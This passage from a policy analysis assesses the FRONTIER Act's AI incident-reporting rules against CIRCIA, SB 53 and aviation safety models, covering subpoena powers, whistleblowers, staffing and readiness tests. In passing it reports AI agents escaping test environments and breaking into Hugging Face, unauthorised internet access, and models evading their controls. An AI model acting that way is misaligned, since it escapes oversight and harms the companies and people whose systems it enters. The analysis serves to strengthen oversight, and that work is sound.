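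The Under Secretary could require more detailed reports by regulation, but that would help only with questions that arise after every incident. The Attorney General could sue over a missing or inadequate report and demand evidence in the litigation, but this would be slow, and the government would need some evidence before suing.

The criticism is less accurate for very large developers. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order one of them to have a special assessment by an independent verification organisation. The assessors would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and the Under Secretary could then obtain their report and supporting material. The assessment could produce a better technical account than a subpoena would, because the assessors could question engineers and examine the model.

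But the power depends on the licensing rules, which could be late, and arranging an assessment could take weeks. An assessment would therefore be a poor way to find out on the second day of an incident whether an escaped model was still running.

Moran's bill would give the Secretary much stronger powers to inspect records, take testimony under oath, issue subpoenas and, after offering a hearing, impose penalties. But these powers are for checking compliance with the reporting duty, so a developer could resist a wider investigation into why its model failed. Independent accident investigators usually have the authority to conduct that kind of investigation.

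SB 53 gives the office that receives reports no power to demand more, but California's attorney general can use general investigative powers, including subpoenas. The act's penalties are also limited to large developers that fail to report.

The FRONTIER Act's fines could also take a much larger share of revenue from smaller developers. A company that barely qualified as a very large developer would average about $4.6 million a day in revenue, and the maximum fine would be roughly a fifth of that. For a company that barely qualified as a large developer, the maximum would be more than 20 times its daily revenue. Courts could impose smaller fines, but the bill does not specify what they should consider. Moran's bill lists factors such as the seriousness of the violation, the developer's history and any good-faith effort to comply.

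The sponsors could fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act by copying CIRCIA's request and subpoena, with two changes. If an incident is still under way, the developer should have hours, not three days, to answer the request. The penalty for reporting late should also still apply after the developer answers, or developers would have the same reason to wait that companies have under CIRCIA.

### Why employees matter

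CISA can begin with a request because a cyberattack often leaves signs that outsiders can see, such as a service outage, a criminal gang advertising the stolen data, or another victim's report that identifies the same intruder. CIRCIA does not protect employees who report an incident their company has concealed, but these signs can still alert CISA.

An AI incident inside a developer may leave no such signs. If a model evades its controls on the company's own computers and staff shut it down, outsiders may never know. The Hugging Face incident became public because the agents broke into another company. When an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, only people inside OpenAI could have reported it.

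Employees can therefore raise the chance of discovery, which had the largest effect in the example above. They can also tell the government when a report is misleading, which is hard to learn from the report itself.

The contents list of the sponsors' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on "anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". The FRONTIER Act has no such section, so critics are right that the sponsors dropped it. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, and an employee could use that route. But if the developer identified the employee and dismissed them for reporting, the bill would offer no remedy.

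SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, because that clause concerns reporting by developers, not employees.

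SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers an escaped model while repairing a server might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations. Staff in other states may have less protection, since federal whistleblower laws mostly cover particular industries or kinds of misconduct.

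Confidentiality agreements can also discourage employees from reporting. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could stop staff from taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Even an agreement that would fail in court may deter employees who don't want to pay a lawyer to contest it.

Developers reasonably worry that an employee who files a report may have seen only part of an incident, misunderstood a planned test or disclosed security details to people who should not have them. The undefined term "loss of control" makes honest mistakes more likely. But a confidential federal channel is safer than a leak to the press, and the Under Secretary can check a report with the developer before acting on it.

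Congress should restore the whistleblower section and extend it to contractors, who may run tests or maintain the developer's systems. The section should protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a reportable incident, even if they turn out to be wrong, and make any agreement that forbids such reports unenforceable. An employee's report should also be enough for the Under Secretary to make a formal request to the developer. Otherwise, the Under Secretary could receive a credible warning and have no way to obtain the records that would confirm it.

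## Building an agency that can use the reports

CISA expects roughly 100 CIRCIA reports every working day, so a large part of its work will be finding the important ones. An office for frontier AI incidents would probably receive fewer than three a day, but some would describe unfamiliar failures that experts would have to understand within hours. The FRONTIER Act gives that work to a new office without authorising any money for it.

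### What CISA must do with a report

Suppose a water company tells CISA on a Friday evening that an intruder is using an unknown flaw in its remote-control software. Because the threat is continuing, CISA must immediately look for technical traces and defensive advice that it can send to other likely targets without naming the company. By Saturday evening it must also share the report with the appropriate federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for the water sector. The President or a designee decides which other agencies should receive it.

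The U.S. Code also gives CISA slower tasks. It has to combine reports to learn which defences are failing, and work with other agencies to track ransom payments. After an incident that threatens national security, the economy or public safety, it must review what happened and publish ways to prevent similar incidents. In its monthly briefings to congressional leaders, it must summarise how the government has used the reports, which should help Congress judge whether they are worth collecting.

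The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions require much less.

| Task | CIRCIA | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Review reports | Immediately, if a threat is continuing | Required for developers' reports, with no deadline |
| Share with federal agencies | Within 24 hours | No duty |
| Warn likely targets | Required, without naming the victim | No duty |
| Review serious incidents and publish lessons | Required | No duty |
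| Inform the public | Every quarter | No duty |
| Inform Congress | Every month | Every year, starting by 1 January 2028 |

The Under Secretary could probably issue warnings anyway, but the bill requires the office to restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know. A cautious official might read that as a reason not to tell CISA or another developer about a theft. CIRCIA includes duties to share reports and issue warnings, which the bill's sponsors could copy almost unchanged.

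The annual report to Congress also needs a later due date. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the first report could be due four days after the reporting mechanism opened.

### The volume CISA expects

In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that companies would send 210,525 reports, including supplements, between 2023 and 2033. None could arrive before the final rule, then due in October 2025, so the estimate covers a little over eight years. That is about 25,500 reports a year, or roughly 100 per working day.

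If an analyst needs 45 minutes to read a report and decide what to do with it, nine or ten analysts could keep up with the average number of reports. But an attack through a widely used supplier, like the one on SolarWinds, could bring hundreds of reports in one week. CISA would then need the same analysts to work out how the attack spread and whom to warn.

CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over the 11 years, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government. The government's share averages about $109 million a year, or $5,700 per report, and covers the staff and technology needed to receive, analyse and share reports. Companies would spend the most on learning the rule, then on preserving evidence, and then on reporting itself. A shorter form would therefore reduce the total cost only modestly, although it would save companies time when they are busiest.

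Congress gave CISA $73.9 million for CIRCIA in the 2024 budget, which a senior official told reporters was less than the agency had requested, according to MeriTalk. For 2025, CISA sought $116 million to staff the work fully, The Record reported. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* suggested that Congress might examine whether CISA could produce useful intelligence from the reports.

CISA had more than 3,000 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a third of them over the following year. Geller reported that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams. That would replace perhaps a quarter of those who left, and it is unclear how many of the new staff will handle incident reports. Many will need training and security clearances first, so the shortage could seriously limit what CISA does with the reports.

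Better forms can save analysts some time. The voluntary form CISA released in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malicious software, deception of staff, hacking techniques or an insider, Mascellino reported. CISA also removed duplicate questions and wants the answers to help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026).

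Standard answers make it easier to connect incidents. If a hospital and a gas company each choose the same attack technique from a list, software can match their reports before anyone reads the descriptions. An analyst still has to decide whether the incidents are related, since many unrelated attackers use the same techniques.

### Fewer reports, harder cases

Nobody knows how many reports a federal AI office would receive. No count of reports under California's SB 53 appears to be public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual summaries until January 2027. Even if a dozen developers each sent a report every week, the office would receive only two or three per working day, about a fortieth of CISA's expected volume.

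The definition of an incident could change that number considerably. If every loss of control that California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI counted as an incident under the FRONTIER Act, one company's tests could have produced more than 80 reports.

Reports from the public could add many more. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to run, had collected 2,813 reports of 547 incidents by September 2023. The incidents included a chatbot that gave harmful advice about eating and a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon. Hardly any such cases would be critical safety incidents, but someone would have to read the reports to find the ones that were.

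Developers' reports would be fewer but would take more work. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident to a federal office by 23 July, officials would have had to find out quickly:

- whether the software flaw that let the agents escape also exposed other developers' test environments;
- which other online services the agents had entered, and whether the owners knew;
- whether every version of the unreleased model was really off;
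- whether a foreign intelligence service already knew about the flaw.

A good cybersecurity analyst could investigate the flaw and contact the affected services. Checking the shutdown, which OpenAI got wrong at first, would require someone who understands how a developer stores, copies and runs its models. Answering the question about foreign intelligence would require classified information, so some staff would need clearances and a secure place to work.

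People with these skills can earn far more at an AI company than the normal government pay scale allows. The sponsors' June draft would have let the government pay technical experts above that scale, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

The office would also need staff at night and on weekends, however few reports arrived. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees. Having both a cybersecurity specialist and an AI specialist on duty would take about ten. The office could need fewer if one of the two specialists were on call at home, provided that person could read confidential reports securely.

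Published budgets give only a rough idea of the cost. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a voluntary AI reporting hub would need $10 million to $25 million a year. It based the range partly on CIRCIA's 2024 funding and partly on the start-up budget of the government's AI testing centre. A mandatory system staffed around the clock would probably cost more, but should still cost much less than CIRCIA.

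### Choosing who receives AI reports

The June draft would have sent incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the Department of Commerce. It would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI and gives the work to the new Under Secretary.

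A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that only one sentence, in the bill's definitions, establishes the position of Under Secretary. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. The bill authorises no money for the Under Secretary and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers.

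The table compares the new office with two existing agencies that could receive the reports instead.

| | New Under Secretary | CAISI | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Would have to hire it | Already tests frontier models | Mainly in cybersecurity |
| Secure systems | Would have to build or borrow them | Works with developers' confidential models | Handles sensitive and classified reports |
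| Response at any hour | None yet | Not set up for emergencies | Has a 24-hour operations centre |
| Trust from developers | Uncertain, because the office would regulate them | Built through voluntary testing | Does not regulate most companies, but knows AI developers less well |

CAISI has the most relevant expertise but has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It was the centre's second leadership change in three months, and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to take over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

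A month earlier, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had written to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also notes that President Trump's June executive order on AI gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA. An administration can easily sideline a centre that Congress has not established in law, so making CAISI the recipient of incident reports would be risky unless Congress first passed a law establishing it.

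Croxton and colleagues preferred NIST to CISA in 2024 because NIST works closely with companies and does not enforce rules against them. They also doubted that CISA had the expertise for chemical and biological threats or algorithmic discrimination. But they were designing a voluntary system for a much wider range of harms, and CISA is well suited to handling the theft of model weights.

Splitting the work among agencies looks better than giving it all to one. CISA's operations centre could answer urgent calls at any hour and deal with intrusions and software flaws. AI specialists at the Department of Commerce, including CAISI's existing staff, could analyse what the model did. The Forum similarly recommends building on the procedures and people that institutions already use for other incidents.

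The drawback is that each agency may assume the other is handling a case. The Under Secretary should therefore have final responsibility for every AI report, and the two agencies should agree in writing who calls the developer and who issues warnings. Congress would also have to pay for CISA's part, since CISA cannot easily spare people from CIRCIA.

### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

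The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many did not trust the agency, because it could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which does not regulate pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake.
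2. Experienced aviation analysts read it and may call the person for details.
3. NASA removes anything that identifies the person and sends back a receipt, which a pilot can use to seek protection from a penalty.
4. NASA warns the FAA or others about urgent hazards and adds the anonymous account to a public database.

The system has received more than two million reports. Because people choose whether to report, a rise in reports of a hazard doesn't prove that the hazard has become more common. The system's main use is to find problems that nobody was counting.

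Companies can voluntarily send CISA reports that CIRCIA doesn't require and receive the same protections as for required reports, but CISA left voluntary reports out of its 2024 rulemaking. CISA receives both required and voluntary reports directly, not through a neutral body.

A voluntary system for AI would be most useful for ambiguous events that make poor triggers for mandatory reporting, such as a model that briefly seems to hide what it is doing. Both engineers and companies should be able to use it, since an engineer may notice a pattern that the company has missed. As with the protection for pilots, a voluntary report should not excuse a developer from reporting a critical safety incident.

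Dixon and Frase argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting because each misses something. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left out many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Mandatory reports are more consistent but cover only what legislators thought to include. Reports from the public can reveal harm that a developer has not seen or would rather not disclose.

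The developers' own sharing arrangement fills part of the gap. The Frontier Model Forum says information shared in the first year of its agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. That is encouraging, but the Forum gives no examples that outsiders could check.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied incident reporting for general-purpose AI by comparing systems in several safety-critical industries, and they treat anonymity as one of the main design choices. Because there are so few frontier developers, the organisation running the system might have to share some lessons only with other developers instead of publishing them.

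Croxton and colleagues compare NIST's potential role to NASA's, but NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which would regulate developers under the FRONTIER Act. Engineers might trust a research organisation outside the department more. Cybersecurity has a partial precedent, since CISA pays the non-profit MITRE Corporation to maintain the main public list of software flaws. Croxton and colleagues would also reward contributors with earlier or fuller access to the collected data, which could encourage companies to report voluntarily.

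### Investigating the causes

The office that receives an urgent report has to limit the damage. Finding out why the incident happened can take months and may show that the regulator made mistakes too, so another body should do it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. After a plane crash, the NTSB can demand records and question witnesses. It usually lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical staff, but not lawyers, to the fact-finding. Its own investigators write the analysis. The NTSB then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes.

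The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, and nobody can use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Injured people can still read the report and look for other evidence of what it describes. This gives them far more information than a confidential incident report does, and the company has less reason to fear cooperating.

The United States briefly had something similar for cybersecurity. In 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in February 2022. Its members were federal officials and private security experts. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email, and it criticised the company's security culture.

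The Cyber Safety Review Board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation. It also had no basis in statute. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating a major Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Nobody had replaced the board by July 2026.

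The board's Microsoft review suggests that independent investigation can work for digital systems, although one strong report is limited evidence. The board's end shows the risk of creating such a body by executive order. An AI board would need a statute giving it a budget, subpoena power and members whom a new administration could not dismiss all at once. Recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened legal protections against dismissal, so Congress could not fully guarantee the members' tenure.

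Dixon and Frase proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Ortega instead proposed giving one agency the power to coordinate emergency containment, examine the AI system, find the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Investigators could run their own tests on the model and would have some access to its internal workings.

An agency that combined these powers could act faster because it would not have to persuade a regulator. But it would also be investigating problems that its own rules might have caused or missed. The NTSB's separation from the FAA is a better model for finding causes, provided the Under Secretary has to answer the board's recommendations publicly by a deadline.

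An AI board would face problems that the NTSB does not. Many of the best experts work for developers or own shares in them, and an investigator from one company should not see a competitor's secrets. NTSB investigations often take more than a year, by which time developers may have replaced the model several times. An AI board would have to publish urgent recommendations before finishing an investigation, as the NTSB sometimes does.

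Congress could start with a small permanent staff and bring in cleared specialists for each case. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act could help with technical work, but a developer hires its own verifier, and that verifier should not lead the investigation if it approved the safeguards that failed.

### Tests before the first deadline

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the ability to respond. It recommends building that ability alongside the reporting requirement, with named staff, clear procedures and enough resources for the expected incidents. The Forum repeats the warning in its slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026.

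The Forum's members would benefit if Congress treated the warning as a reason to postpone the duty. But an unprepared office can still learn something from a report, and it learns nothing if nobody has to send one. Congress should instead set a fixed start date and have the Department of Commerce's inspector general test the office 60 days before it. Each test should have a clear result:

| Test | The office passes if |
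|---|---|
| An inspector telephones at 3 a.m. on a public holiday to report an escaped model | A trained officer answers within 15 minutes and reaches an AI specialist within an hour |
| A developer files a practice report of stolen weights | CISA and the FBI receive it within four hours, and other frontier developers receive a warning within 12 that does not name the victim |
| Analysts receive the records of a past incident, with a false claim that the model is off | They find the contradiction within a day |
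| A practice case depends on classified intelligence | A cleared analyst discusses it with an intelligence official the same day |
| Outside security experts attack the reporting system for two weeks | They cannot read any stored report |
| Three practice reports arrive on the same afternoon | The office assigns each one to a named person and contacts every developer that day |

Four hours may be too short if a report contains classified details, and 12 hours may be too long if the thief is still inside a network that several developers use. The inspector general should settle the exact times with CISA and the developers before the exercise, so that the office cannot dispute the standard after failing to meet it.

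If the office fails a test, developers should still have to report on the start date. The inspector general would publish the result, leaving out details that could help an attacker. Until the office passed, CISA would cover the missing function with money Congress had set aside in advance.
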